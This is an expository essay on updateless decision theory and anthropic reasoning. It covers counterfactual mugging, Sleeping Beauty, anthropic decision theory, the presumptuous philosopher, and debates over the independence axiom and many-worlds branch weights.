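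Daniel Ellsberg's urn, the classic illustration of ambiguity, contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", choosing the bet with known odds each time. Now suppose someone draws a ball, announces that it isn't yellow, and lets people switch to the other bet in the pair. Both choices are now between red and black, and they differ only in what yellow would have paid. People who ignore this difference will pick the same colour both times and so abandon one of their original plans.

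In counterfactual mugging, even an agent with precise weights has to give up either consequentialism, as the updateless agent does, or dynamic consistency, as the conditioning agent does. So dynamic consistency, which justifies conditioning in ordinary cases, is a reason not to condition here. This doesn't contradict the economists' results, because in their models an act affects only the states in which the agent performs it.

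Garrabrant favors dynamic consistency. He has written that reflectively stable agents don't stop caring about the worlds where they would have observed something else. This gives an agent that still cares about both worlds a good reason not to become one that conditions on its observations. It is less clear that it gives the player who already cares only about the tails world any reason to pay. Similarly, someone who planned at 20 to give most of their income to charity may, by 40, care only about their family. They need not regard this change as an error, even though they would have wanted to prevent it at 20.

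In *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023), Julian Stastny asks why someone who wasn't born an updateless agent would want to act like one, since this means doing something that is, to a first approximation, bad by their current judgment. One reason is that a person can commit today to act in future as they would now want to. But the commitment covers only what they learn later, so it gives someone who has always known that the sky is blue no reason to pay in the green-sky case.

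Another reason Stastny considers is that a person may have preferences about the other world. Paying Omega is then not bad by their current preferences, because the $10,000 counts for more than the $100. This reason also applies to people who have always known how the coin fell, so it can justify paying in the green-sky case, at least if they are confident enough that the other world exists. Garrabrant would drop this last condition, since he thinks that existence is not a meaningful concept. Stastny adds that the reason doesn't work for orthodox causal decision theorists, because even if they care about the heads world, nothing they do now causes anything there.

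Stastny's third reason doesn't require caring about other worlds. If Omega predicts people by simulating them, the player may be the simulation, and paying would then bring the prize in the real world. This fails for a selfish causal decision theorist who doesn't want what the real player wants. For example, to predict an agent that wants paperclips, Omega could simulate one that reasons identically but wants staplers, and neither would care about benefiting the other. The fourth reason is that every alternative to updateless choice has serious problems, in particular that it relies on dubious reasoning about one's own existence. Stastny finds this reason the most persuasive, but it leaves open which prior to use.

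### Caring only about worlds one may still be in

If conditioning is a change of values, someone could defend it as a value in its own right. The agent would care only about worlds it might still be in. In a sense this value never changes, because the agent follows the same rule at every moment and each observation only reduces the set of worlds the rule picks out. This value is indexical, meaning it depends on who and where the agent is, like wanting one's own child to do well.

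*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (evidential decision theory), a 2024 post, defends updating on one's own existence. In a comment on it, Dai suggested that such updating may be correct for people with indexical values, and that we may happen to be among the few agent-moments that have them. This leaves open whether we should have such values. Dai found it puzzling that so few agent-moments would share them if they are correct. He concluded that he was in essentially the same position as when he wrote his post on selfish values.

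Extreme cases make indexical values look more reasonable. In an example from *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, Omega puts a bomb in the left of two boxes only if it predicts that the agent will take the right one. Taking the right box requires some cleaning. Omega makes a mistake about once in a trillion trillion cases, and the agent can see a bomb in the left box. Functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory, recommends taking the left box and burning to death. Its proponents sometimes explain that the agent should think of the trillion trillion other versions of itself who benefit from this policy. The post treats this explanation as the same mathematics in different words, and instead describes such choices as commitments.

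The arithmetic favours the left box. If dying is a trillion times as bad as cleaning, a policy of taking the left box has an expected loss of 10¹² × 10⁻²⁴ = 10⁻¹², compared with 1 for the right box. But to act on this after seeing the bomb, the agent must be willing to die so that other versions of itself can avoid some cleaning. Someone who takes the right box may have calculated correctly but care more about their own life than about the combined convenience of people they will never meet. On the caring reading, an opponent can say that this person's values differ from those they would have chosen in advance, but not that the person is wrong about the facts.

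The commitment description makes the case easier to understand if the agent actually committed itself earlier, since people can see why someone might keep a promise that turns out badly. It is less helpful for an agent that first hears of the game when it sees the bomb. The caring reading applies to both agents, but it is very demanding.

Never letting observations change what one cares about also has a drawback. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, a 2025 post, argues that consistency can conflict with learning at the extremes, and gives updateless decision theory as an example. Suppose Omega returns every week and asks for another $100 based on the same coin toss. An updateless agent values paying at $4,950 each time, so it never stops. After a year in the tails world, it has paid $5,200, and its counterpart in the heads world has received $520,000.

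If the weights are beliefs, the agent seems to be refusing to accept that the coin landed tails. If they are degrees of caring, the agent is more like someone who donates to a distant country every week and has no reason to stop just because the country is still distant. The caring explanation requires someone in the heads world to benefit. A player who stops paying because they come to suspect that the heads world isn't real is treating its existence as relevant.

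### Whether updating still means anything

In a comment on *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs*, one of Garrabrant's readers argued that there are no meaningful subjective expectations, only answers to questions about how to act, and so no meaningful way to perform a Bayesian update. The reader would not say that purple pumpkins are unlikely to fall from the sky in the next second, only that people should make decisions as if they won't. Another reader asked whether this view ever leads to different predictions.

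The dispute doesn't affect behaviour in the umbrella example. Both agents take the umbrella under clouds, and both would accept the same bets on rain. They differ over whether 0.6 also measures something else, such as how strongly the agent expects to feel rain. Observations are useful even if it doesn't, because an updateless agent has to look at the sky to know which part of its policy to follow. An agent that never looked would have to choose between always carrying the umbrella, with a loss of 2, and never carrying it, with a loss of 3.5. The best policy that uses the observation has a loss of 1.5, which is 0.5 less than the better of those two.

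In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai presents updating as an approximation to updateless choice, which fits this use of observations. A comment on *EDT with updating double counts* makes a similar point about worlds in which the agent doesn't exist. Excluding these worlds doesn't change an agent's behaviour in normal situations, but it determines whether the agent acts updatelessly in others. The approximation is safe when deciding whether to carry an umbrella because the weather doesn't depend on predictions of anyone's choices. An agent that relies on the approximation has to know that its own situation doesn't depend on such predictions either.

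Updating keeps its ordinary meaning for mathematical facts, at least for Garrabrant. When a reader asked whether he cares about worlds where the 10,000th digit of π is 3 as much as worlds where it is 7, he answered that probabilities still apply to logical uncertainty "just like they used to". Only uncertainty about which world one is in becomes a matter of values. Someone who calculates the digit should therefore revise their credence. Garrabrant added that he might come to think that even logically inconsistent universes exist, in which case he would treat logical uncertainty as a matter of values too.

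Omega can exploit this difference by using a digit of π instead of a coin. Suppose it asks for $100 because the trillionth digit is even, and says it would have paid $10,000 if the digit had been odd. A player who cares about other worlds has no odd-digit world to care about, since the digit is even in all of them. Stastny thinks it makes no sense to have preferences about impossible worlds. But he notes that there may be possible worlds where Omega bet on the opposite parity, so that an even digit wins the prize. A player whose choice matches the choices of people in those worlds would be paying for their benefit.

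## Copies, observers and Sleeping Beauty

In the umbrella example, each world contained one agent who looked at the sky once. Choosing is harder when a world can contain several people who make the same observation, or one person who makes it twice and forgets the first time. The most common such observation is that you exist. Philosophers call reasoning from this fact anthropic reasoning, and they disagree about whether your existence should make you more confident that the world contains many people.

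### Halfers and thirders

The usual test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga published in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and on Tuesday, and give her a drug in between that makes her forget the first waking. Beauty knows all this, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

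Halfers answer 1/2, because Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up, so waking tells her nothing new. Thirders answer 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only a third of the wakings would follow heads. Each answer follows from a general rule. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, defines the two rules roughly as follows:

- Under the self-sampling assumption, you keep the ordinary probability of each world, then reason as if you were a random member of the observers who exist in it.
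- Under the self-indication assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of all the observers who might exist, so worlds with more observers like you gain credence.

| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | Heads, if she learns it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Self-indication | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Both rows contain an odd result. The thirder loses confidence in heads just by waking up. The halfer who learns that it is Monday becomes 2/3 confident of heads, even though the researchers could toss the coin on Monday night, since they don't need the result until Tuesday.

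Self-sampling also depends on which observers Beauty includes in her "reference class", the group she imagines being drawn from. If she includes 98 people outside the experiment, her one waking on heads is one of 99 observers, and her two wakings on tails are two of 100. Comparing 1/99 with 2/100 gives her a credence in heads of about 0.34 instead of 0.5.

The dispute continues. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends 1/2. It argues that if waking lowers Beauty's credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3 by ordinary conditioning, the researchers are not certain to wake her on heads, which contradicts the set-up. (By Bayes' rule, the chance of waking on heads would be at most 2/3.) *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) defends 1/3 on the ground that being awake now differs from being woken at least once. Beauty is awake on one of the two days if the coin landed heads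 and on both if it landed tails. If "now" is equally likely to be either day, the probability that she is awake now is 1/2 given heads and 1 given tails, and conditioning gives 1/3. The halfer's calculation is correct for "woken at least once", but it doesn't settle whether Beauty may treat the present day as a random draw.

### Betting instead of believing

An updateless Beauty doesn't need to settle the probability of heads on waking. She gives the heads worlds and the tails worlds a weight of 1/2 each and never changes these weights. When she wakes, she asks which policy for her awakenings is best, and the answer depends on what she can do and what she values.

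In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi offers Sleeping Beauty a bet at every waking that gains $2 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Always accepting is worth 1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × (1 + 1) = 0, so she is indifferent, as someone with a credence of 1/3 in heads would be. If the researchers settled only one bet per experiment, accepting would be worth 1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × 1 = 0.5, and she would be indifferent only if the gain on heads equalled the loss on tails. She gives heads and tails a weight of 1/2 each in both games, but in the first she loses $1 twice on tails.

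Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, objects to arguments that assume Beauty should maximise her expected winnings. A Beauty who did so, and could stake any fraction of her money at even odds, would bet everything on tails at every waking, and would eventually go broke if the experiment were repeated. He has her maximise the long-run growth of her wealth instead. If she stakes a fraction b on tails at each waking, then from Sunday's point of view she maximises

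½ log(1 − b) + ½ · 2 log(1 + b).

When she wakes, with a credence of 1/3 in heads, she maximises ⅓ log(1 − b) + ⅔ log(1 + b). This is two thirds of the first expression, so both give b = 1/3. A halfer who considers each waking separately would stake nothing, since to her it is an even bet on a fair coin.

Such a halfer can also accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Suppose she has $100. On Sunday she accepts a bet that doubles her money on tails and costs her 34.3% of it on heads. At each waking she accepts a bet that adds 50% to her money on heads and costs her 32.3% of it on tails. Each bet looks favourable to her by Abramowitz's standard. But she ends with about $98.50 on heads and, because she takes the second bet twice, about $91.60 on tails. Abramowitz proves that no such set of bets can guarantee a loss for a thirder who uses his standard.

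This doesn't show that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3, because she could avoid the trap by noticing that any policy for waking applies twice on tails. Armstrong points out that an evidential decision theorist who uses self-sampling generally makes the same choices as a causal decision theorist who uses self-indication. Suppose a coupon costs £x and pays £1 on tails, and Beauty can buy one at each waking. The evidential theorist, with a credence of 1/2 in heads, counts both purchases on tails and expects to gain ½ · (−x) + ½ · 2(1 − x). The causal theorist, with a credence of 1/3 in heads, counts only the present purchase and expects to gain ⅓ · (−x) + ⅔ · (1 − x). Both will pay up to £2/3.

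### Chocolates that Beauty forgets

When Beauty bets money, her gains and losses add up in one account. Matolcsi gets a less clear-cut result when Beauty bets pleasures that she will forget. At each waking, she chooses between getting a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting one if a random number generator produces a number below p. If she had a probability of heads, it would be the p at which she is indifferent between the two offers.

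Choosing the coin gives her one chocolate with probability 1/2. If she chooses the generator, she gets a chocolate with probability p on heads and has two independent chances of getting one on tails. If a second, forgotten chocolate is worth as much as the first, the generator is worth

½ · p + ½ · 2p = 3p/2,

which equals 1/2 when p = 1/3.

Now suppose that having the same experience twice, with no memory of the first time, is no better than having it once. On tails, all that matters is whether she gets at least one chocolate. The chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p². She is indifferent when

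½ · p + ½ · (2p − p²) = ½,

which simplifies to p² − 3p + 1 = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is p = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. If the second chocolate is worth half as much as the first, p is about 0.354. Matolcsi's own intuition is that two forgotten chocolates are somewhat better than one but not twice as good, so his answer lies somewhere between 0.333 and 0.382.

Neither halfers nor thirders defend 0.382 as a credence, and it depends on how the random numbers are drawn, which has nothing to do with the coin. If the researchers drew one random number and used it for both wakings, then on tails Beauty would get a chocolate on both days with probability p and otherwise get none. If repeated pleasures count only once, the generator would be worth p, and she would be indifferent at p = 1/2. Matolcsi therefore declines to choose between the two assumptions, although he thinks self-indication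 is generally closer to correct. When he imagines betting on whether a happy planet appears somewhere far away, he gets 1/3 again, because two happy planets are twice as good as one.

### How much Beauty cares about her copies

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory turns this dependence on values into a general method. He describes it as the version of updateless decision theory for anthropic problems. It uses only the ordinary probabilities of the worlds, the agent's utility function and the fact that identical copies make identical choices. To make the copies easier to tell apart, he uses a variant in which the researchers create one person on heads and two on tails, in identical rooms. The two possible people are Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. On heads, each is equally likely to be the one created.

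Each person who exists can buy the coupon that pays £1 on tails. Suppose it costs 60p. The buyer on heads loses 60p, and each of the two buyers on tails gains 40p. Whether buying is a good policy depends on how Beauty combines these amounts:

| What Beauty cares about | Counted on heads | Counted on tails | Value of buying at 60p | Highest price she will pay | Matching assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
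| Everyone's total gain | −60p | +80p | +10p | 67p | Self-indication |
| Everyone's average gain | −60p | +40p | −10p | 50p | Self-sampling |
| Herself, defined physically | −60p if she exists, otherwise 0 | +40p | +5p | 67p | Self-indication |
| Herself, defined psychologically | −60p | +40p | −10p | 50p | Self-sampling |

A physically selfish agent cares only about one particular body. If the coin lands heads, there is a half chance that this body doesn't exist and so loses nothing. A psychologically selfish agent cares on heads about whichever person exists, because that person has exactly her mind, but on tails only about herself. An agent that wants only to advance a cause, such as making as many paperclips as possible, behaves like one that adds up everyone's gains, because both purchases on tails help the cause.

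Caring about an average also reproduces the oddities of self-sampling. If Beauty cares about the average gain of a group that includes 98 people outside the experiment, the highest price she will pay rises from 50p to about 66p. A halfer's credence in tails rises by the same amount when those people are added to the reference class. If Beauty instead cares only about the average of her copies and learns that it is Monday, her own gain on tails makes up only half of the average. Buying is then worth ½ · (−x) + ½ · ½(1 − x), so she will pay no more than 33p for a bet on a fair coin. A halfer would pay the same price, having become 2/3 confident of heads on learning that it is Monday.

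Armstrong needs different principles for different rows. In the original problem, Beauty can decide on Sunday what she wants her later selves to do, and he assumes she can commit them to it. When the researchers create people from scratch, there is no earlier self, so he also assumes that how a problem came about doesn't matter if the agents, choices and consequences are the same. The selfish cases require a third principle, that the choices should be the same if the possible joint decisions and their utilities are the same. A causal decision theorist can reject this, because one copy's purchase doesn't cause the other's. Armstrong suggests thinking of the principle as a deal that every selfish agent would like all the others to keep.

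Armstrong extends the theory to copies that aren't quite identical. Suppose all the copies serve one cause, but each has an even chance of liking the coupon's colour and so valuing it at 5p more. They can no longer assume that they always choose alike, but they can assume it when the price is below 67p or above 72p. He calls such an assumption self-confirming, because it comes true if the copies act on it. He doesn't explain how agents with different interests should choose between several such assumptions, which he regards as a problem of negotiation.

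### The presumptuous philosopher

Nick Bostrom devised a thought experiment to show that self-indication has absurd consequences. Physicists have narrowed the theories of the universe down to two, and the evidence doesn't favour either. One theory predicts a trillion times as many observers as the other. The physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother. He argues that because he exists, the theory with more observers is a trillion times as likely to be true. If the experiment went ahead and favoured the smaller universe, with a one-in-a-million chance of error, he would still give odds of about a million to one in favour of the larger.

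*The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* accepts that the philosopher is right, provided the two theories really are about equally likely before anyone considers the number of observers. This doesn't mean accepting every theory with a huge population. A theory that each planet has an astronomical number of copies on "other planes", for example, can be so unlikely to begin with that its population doesn't make up for it.

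On the caring reading, the philosopher's certainty becomes a stronger concern for larger populations. Suppose he and everyone like him can take a bet that wins $1 if the universe is large and loses L dollars if it is small. If the small universe contains N such people, the large one contains a trillion times N. With equal weights, the total value of a policy of accepting is

½ · 10¹² · N − ½ · N · L,

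so someone who cares about the total accepts as long as L is less than a trillion. He still gives each theory a weight of 1/2. He accepts because a trillion times as many people win if the universe is large. If he cares about the average gain, he accepts only if L is less than 1.

The odds depend on the number of presumptuous philosophers in each universe, not the number of observers. Armstrong notes that if each universe contained exactly one such philosopher, self-indication itself would give even odds. The philosopher would be far more likely to exist as someone in the large universe, but less likely, by the same factor, to be that philosopher in particular.

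Armstrong thinks this removes the paradox, since betting heavily on the large universe is no stranger than maximising expected utility when the stakes are enormous and the probabilities tiny. But many people find that strange too, and the philosopher still acts in the way that would annoy the physicists. Suppose the experiment would cost every inhabitant $1, but skipping it and wrongly relying on the large-universe theory would cost every inhabitant of the small universe $1 billion. Someone who cares about the total cost to all inhabitants skips the experiment, because the dollars saved in the large universe outweigh the losses in the small one a thousand to one.

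Caring about the average avoids this conclusion but leads to another. The doomsday argument, which uses self-sampling, holds that humanity will probably die out soon, because we would be unusually early humans if trillions were still to come. Armstrong reproduces it with two coupons. One pays £1 if humanity survives, and the other pays £1 if an unrelated, equally likely event happens. Suppose each has a chance of 1/2, and that there will be 100 billion humans in total if humanity dies out and 1,000 billion if it survives. The survival coupon pays only when the £1 is averaged over 1,000 billion people. The other coupon may pay when there are only 100 billion, so it is worth 5.5 times as much to someone who cares about the average. This person bets as if they expected humanity to die out, even though they give extinction a weight of only 1/2.

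An agent can care about something other than a simple total or average. If it weights observers as UDASSA does, the people in a world share a limited weight however many there are, so it won't take the philosopher's trillion-to-one bet just because the larger universe has more people. *SUDT*, a LessWrong post that simplifies updateless decision theory for puzzles of this kind, claims that for many of them the theory gives "the obviously correct solution". This is plausible when everyone agrees on what counts as a good outcome, as with bets whose proceeds go into one account. The philosopher's case depends on how the value of a world changes with the number of people in it, and ethicists disagree about that at least as much as Elga's readers disagree about Sleeping Beauty.

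### What a selfish Beauty wants

Armstrong says that a selfish philosopher will bet at even odds, so there is no paradox. His own analysis supports this only for psychological selfishness. A physically selfish philosopher cares about one body, which is a trillion times as likely to exist in the large universe as in the small one. For him, a bet that gains 1 if the universe is large and loses L if it is small is worth ½ · 1 − ½ · 10⁻¹² · L. He therefore accepts odds of nearly a trillion to one, as someone who cares about the total would.

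So the answer depends on what a selfish agent means by "me". Armstrong compares selfish copies to two nationalists from different countries who both believe in "my country, right or wrong". They would describe their preferences in the same words but want different things. Likewise, two copies of Beauty who each say "everything to me" want different things, although their minds are identical.

None of the three designs for a selfish agent in Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* straightforwardly makes Beauty selfish towards her copies. If her values contain a detailed description of herself, both copies fit it on tails. If she stops caring about everyone who hasn't made the same observations, she still cares about both copies, because both have seen the same room, and she will pay up to 67p for the coupon. If she then learns that it is Monday, she stops caring about her Tuesday copy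 and will pay only 50p, as a thirder would.

The remaining design is an agent that values only its own perceptions. One of Dai's readers saw no mystery here, since people are connected only to their own nervous systems and feel only their own pain. Dai answered that this design still has the problems he had described. Sleeping Beauty adds another, because her Monday and Tuesday wakings share one nervous system. The designer has to decide whether a pleasure she will have tomorrow, after forgetting today, counts as hers.

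Another reader asked whether people are really selfish in their values, or whether they wrongly assume that other people's experiences are less real than their own. If they are making that mistake, they should want to correct it. If they are really selfish, there is no mistake to correct, but Armstrong still doubts that selfishness is a stable attitude. He thinks that agents who can change their definition of selfishness will have a motive to do so, like the person in Dai's discussion who would rather become a different kind of agent before being copied.

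### What Beauty may still want to know

Under anthropic decision theory, Beauty can work out what to do once she knows what she values, but she may still wonder how the coin landed. Unlike Greaves's Alice, who knows before a quantum measurement that every outcome will occur, Beauty is in a world where the coin landed one way, and she doesn't know which. One of Matolcsi's readers objected that winning hypothetical bets is a different idea from measuring how likely something is, even if the two always give the same numbers. On this view, the bet in Sleeping Beauty is simply about getting the truth right.

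The objection is more pressing when Beauty has a visitor. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* describes an outsider, Prince Probability, who meets Beauty while she is awake and lowers his credence in heads to 1/3. If he chose one of the two days at random, this is ordinary conditioning, because he had only an even chance of finding her awake if the coin landed heads. Nobody has copied him or erased his memory. If Beauty is a halfer, the two can share everything they know and still disagree about the coin.

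The caring reading explains part of this disagreement. The Prince will pay up to 67p for a coupon that pays £1 on tails. A Beauty who cares about the average gain of her copies will pay only 50p, even with the Prince in the room, because on tails she is one of two copies and her gain counts for half. They can agree on all the facts and still name different prices. But the caring reading doesn't determine what credence she should report if nothing depends on her answer, a question the Prince can answer.

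Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, tries to find Beauty's credence in heads without using bets or treating her as a random observer. He proposes that people should condition on everything they know, including their exact memories, and not only on the fact that they are observers. When Beauty wakes, she notices many small details, such as an itch or a noise in the corridor. Suppose each waking independently has a small chance ε of producing exactly the experience she is having. The chance that this experience occurs is ε on heads and 2ε − ε² on tails, since tails gives two wakings. Her credence in heads is then 1/(3 − ε), which is very close to 1/3.

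If the two wakings were certain to be identical, ε would be 1 and the same formula would give 1/2, because the experience would be certain to occur on either heads or tails. The formula counts an experience once even if it occurs twice, like the Beauty who thinks a second, forgotten chocolate adds nothing. She was making a judgement about value, whereas Neal's calculation counts the experience once because it takes Beauty's evidence to be that someone has this experience. A thirder who thinks the number of wakings should still matter has to defend a different account of what Beauty learns on waking.

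## Whether value adds up across worlds that all exist

The Beauty who sees no point in a second, forgotten chocolate doesn't add up separate values for her two wakings. An updateless agent can share her preferences, because both wakings happen in one possible world and U(w, π) can depend on that world's history in any way. But the formula has to add values across worlds, and the usual justification for this assumes that only one of the worlds is real.

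### The independence axiom

Suppose someone prefers a concert ticket to a book and can choose between two gambles on a coin toss. Both give an umbrella on tails, but on heads one gives the ticket and the other gives the book. It seems clear that they should take the gamble with the ticket, and that they should still take it if both gave a car on tails. The independence axiom generalises this: if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and C is better than a gamble between B and C with the same odds, whatever C is. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy this axiom and three less controversial ones chooses as if maximising expected utility.

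In *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009), Wei Dai gives the usual reason for accepting the axiom, which is that what happens in one possible world shouldn't affect what someone prefers in another, since only one of them is actual. If a coin toss decides whether someone gets a ticket or an umbrella, and they get the ticket, the umbrella can't make it any better or worse.

Dai noticed that this reason fails for people who don't know where they are within a world. In his example, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and your copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A, button B gives you vaccine B, and button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. Exactly one of the vaccines works, and each is equally likely to be that one. You want at least one of you to be protected. Whichever button you both press, the expected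 number of protected people is 1. But only button C guarantees that someone is protected, so you press C.

The result "I get vaccine A" has no fixed utility here, because its value depends on what the other person gets. Dai points out that one can instead assign utilities to what happens to both people, but then the probability of being the original doesn't affect the decision.

Vladimir Nesov replied that independence breaks down for every kind of uncertainty, because possible worlds can trade with each other. Suppose two worlds of equal weight each contain one agent, who can produce either 1 unit of what it values or 3 units of what the other agent values. If both serve themselves, each gets a weighted total of 0.5. If both serve each other, each gets 1.5. The lesson is the same as in counterfactual mugging, but both agents still add up weighted amounts, so trade isn't an objection to the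 weighted sum. In the vaccine game, by contrast, the person's preferences connect the two rooms, and an agent could have preferences of that kind about whole worlds.

### Two books in two worlds

Suppose two worlds both exist and an agent gives each a weight of 0.5. In each world, a library is on fire, and the agent can save only one of two books, a poem or a history. It wants both books to survive somewhere and doesn't mind which survives where. It therefore prefers either policy that saves different books in the two worlds to either policy that saves the same book in both.

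| Book saved in the first world, second world | The agent's ranking | Sum if the worlds value the books alike | Sum if they value them differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poem, history | Better | 9 | 10 |
| History, poem | Better | 9 | 4 |
| Poem, poem | Worse | 10 | 7 |
| History, history | Worse | 8 | 7 |

The third column gives the weighted sums if the poem is worth 10 and the history 8 in either world. Saving the poem in both worlds has the highest sum. In the last column, the poem is worth 10 and the history 4 in the first world, and these values are swapped in the second. Saving the poem in the first world and the history in the second now has the highest sum, and the opposite mixed policy has the lowest.

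No caring measure represents this agent in the updateless formula, whatever the weights and utilities. Let p₁ and h₁ be the values of saving the poem and the history in the first world, each multiplied by that world's weight, and let p₂ and h₂ be the same for the second world. The mixed policies have totals of p₁ + h₂ and h₁ + p₂, and the uniform ones have totals of p₁ + p₂ and h₁ + h₂. If each mixed policy had a higher total than each uniform one, the mixed pair would have the larger sum, but both pairs sum to p₁ + h₁ + p₂ + h₂.

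The weighted sum allows diminishing returns within a world, but not across worlds. If one world has two libraries, saving the poem in both might be worth 10 and saving one of each book might be worth 16, because both libraries contribute to the utility of the same world. The agent in the example has diminishing returns on the poem across worlds, as does the quantum gambler who only wants at least one future self to do well.

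One way to keep the sum is to describe the outcomes more fully. The outcome in the first world could be "the poem survives here and the history survives elsewhere", with a utility of 1, while "the poem survives here and elsewhere" has a utility of 0. The mixed policies then total 1 and the uniform ones 0, as the agent wants. But the totals would be the same with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so the weights no longer measure anything. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026), a LessWrong post that argues against the axiom, objects that this method can reconcile any behaviour with independence, which makes the axiom empty.

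The general form of Dai's theory can represent the agent because it allows a utility function over combinations of histories. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that a policy will save both books and thinks it will otherwise save the same book twice. The policy is then worth 0.9. *Towards a New Decision Theory* still multiplies utilities by probabilities here, but the probabilities measure uncertainty about the policy's results, not how much each world matters. Dai called even this use of expected utility a temporary placeholder.

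The agent's preference for a mixed policy makes sense only if both worlds exist. If just one does, exactly one book survives under every policy, so there is no reason to prefer a mixed one. Even if both exist, nobody who has lost the history can ever read the surviving copy, so someone might ask what good it does. If books matter only because people read them, their value belongs to the readers in each world, and adding it up across worlds seems right. But many people would be glad to know that a lost language was still spoken on a planet they could never reach, which is a reason to care about variety as well as readers.

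Abandoning the sum can also give an agent a reason to randomize. Suppose the agent can't tell which of the two worlds it is in. Without randomizing, it saves the same book in both. If it tosses a coin in each world, and the tosses are independent, there is an even chance that each book survives in one of the worlds. The rescuer at the lake added up separate values, and so had nothing to gain from a coin.

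### Price's objection to Greaves

Greaves holds that someone whose world splits into quantum branches should maximise the branch-weighted sum of her successors' utilities. Huw Price replies in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008) that if all the branches are real, people may have preferences about the whole set of them. Greaves's rule is one way of ranking such sets. Rationality requires people to act on their preferences, but it doesn't determine which preferences they should have. Someone who ranks the sets differently would therefore be irrational to follow Greaves's rule.

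Price tries to show that reasonable people might rank them differently. He imagines losing his right leg to a shark. A hospital offers to clone his left leg, reverse the copy and attach it, with a small risk of something going wrong. He would accept. Then he learns that the surgeons will clone his whole body, take the leg from the clone and leave a legless twin in another ward, who will be handed the consent form that "he" signed. Price is now much less happy about the operation. It doesn't help him to know that he will certainly be the one with two legs, or that the other ward is in a branch with very low weight.

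He compares the choice to problems of distributive justice, where a weighted sum always allows small gains for many people to outweigh a large loss for one. Suppose a parent can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. Nobody is worse off under the second will, but Price thinks many people would consider it worse because it is unjust. Someone who thought about their successors in this way might

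- refuse to let any of them fall below some minimum for the sake of modest gains to the others;
- accept small losses for most of them so that one is certain to win a lottery;
- accept fewer successors if those who remain are better off, as in quantum Russian roulette.

A weighted sum can represent some of these preferences. For example, an agent that values a jackpot highly enough will buy the lottery ticket anyway. But a sum in which more money is always better can't prefer the equal will. It also can't guarantee each successor a minimum regardless of branch weight. If losing both legs is worth −100 and keeping them is worth 1, a branch weight of 0.001 for the legless successor gives a total of 0.999 − 0.1, or about 0.9, so the sum favours the operation.

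One of the replies Price discusses is Greaves's suggestion, at a conference in 2007, that Alice's case differs from ordinary distributive justice because all the recipients are Alice. Price answers that decision theory depends only on what the chooser cares about at the time. For example, someone arranging the future of a group of children has no reason to stop treating them equally on learning that she will be reincarnated as one of them.

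Greaves can also say that her weights already measure how much each successor matters. Price asks why they should. Before an ordinary operation, he cares little about a possible self who loses both legs, because he is confident that this person will never exist. On the many-worlds view, the person does exist, and "it is real pain, despite its weight". Greaves would need a reason to give so little weight to people she is certain are real, and she has only her primitive principle.

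But if the legless successor's low weight makes no difference at all, an absolute minimum for every successor forbids almost everything, since even crossing a road leaves some successor hit by a car. Price himself notes that whatever someone intends to do, some of their successors will fail to do it. An agent that believes in many worlds and still crosses roads therefore has to let weights affect its decisions.

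This doesn't restore the weighted sum. The agent could take the weighted average of its successors' payoffs and subtract the gap between the highest and lowest. With seven branches of equal weight, six at $1,100 and one at $1,000, this gives about $1,086 − $100 = $986, which is less than the $1,000 it gives when every branch gets $1,000. The rule uses branch weights, but it isn't a weighted sum of separate values. Such a rule can still let other branches outweigh a terrible outcome in a tiny branch, if utilities are bounded and the deduction for inequality also shrinks with the branch's weight.

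In *Objective Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, Wilson distinguishes objections that deny many-worlds quantum mechanics involves any suitable kind of uncertainty from objections to the premises of Wallace's proof. Price makes both, since he thinks some of Wallace's axioms already presuppose that uncertainty.

An updateless agent could accept all of Price's claims about branches and still keep its prior weights, because a preference for equality among the branches of one world can go into U(w, π). But if the mathematical multiverse is real, Price's argument also applies to possible worlds, because every world would then exist and, in Price's view, people can have preferences about anything that exists.

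### Geometric rationality

Another argument for independence is that agents who violate it lose money. *On The Independence Axiom* traces the best version to Peter Hammond, who showed in 1988 that dynamic consistency and consequentialism together imply the axiom. Updateless agents reject consequentialism, so Hammond's result doesn't apply to them.

Garrabrant drew this conclusion in December 2022, in a comment that the post quotes. Every argument he knew for expected utility assumed that an agent stops caring about the worlds its observations exclude. He wrote that the discovery of updateless choice should have led people to realise "that all of utility theory is wrong". He later clarified that rational agents may maximise expected utility but don't have to. Nesov added that an updateless agent makes only one decision, the choice of a policy, so it has no other decisions to be consistent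 with.

Garrabrant's alternative is geometric rationality. He imagines a married couple choosing where to live. The wife prefers Atlanta, but the husband's preference for Boston is stronger, so they would choose Boston. However, there is an 80% chance that he will get a job in California, which he would love and which she likes about as much as Boston. They decide to move to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because the California worlds already satisfy his preferences so well. This violates independence, since adding the same 80% chance of California to both options reverses the couple's preference between them.

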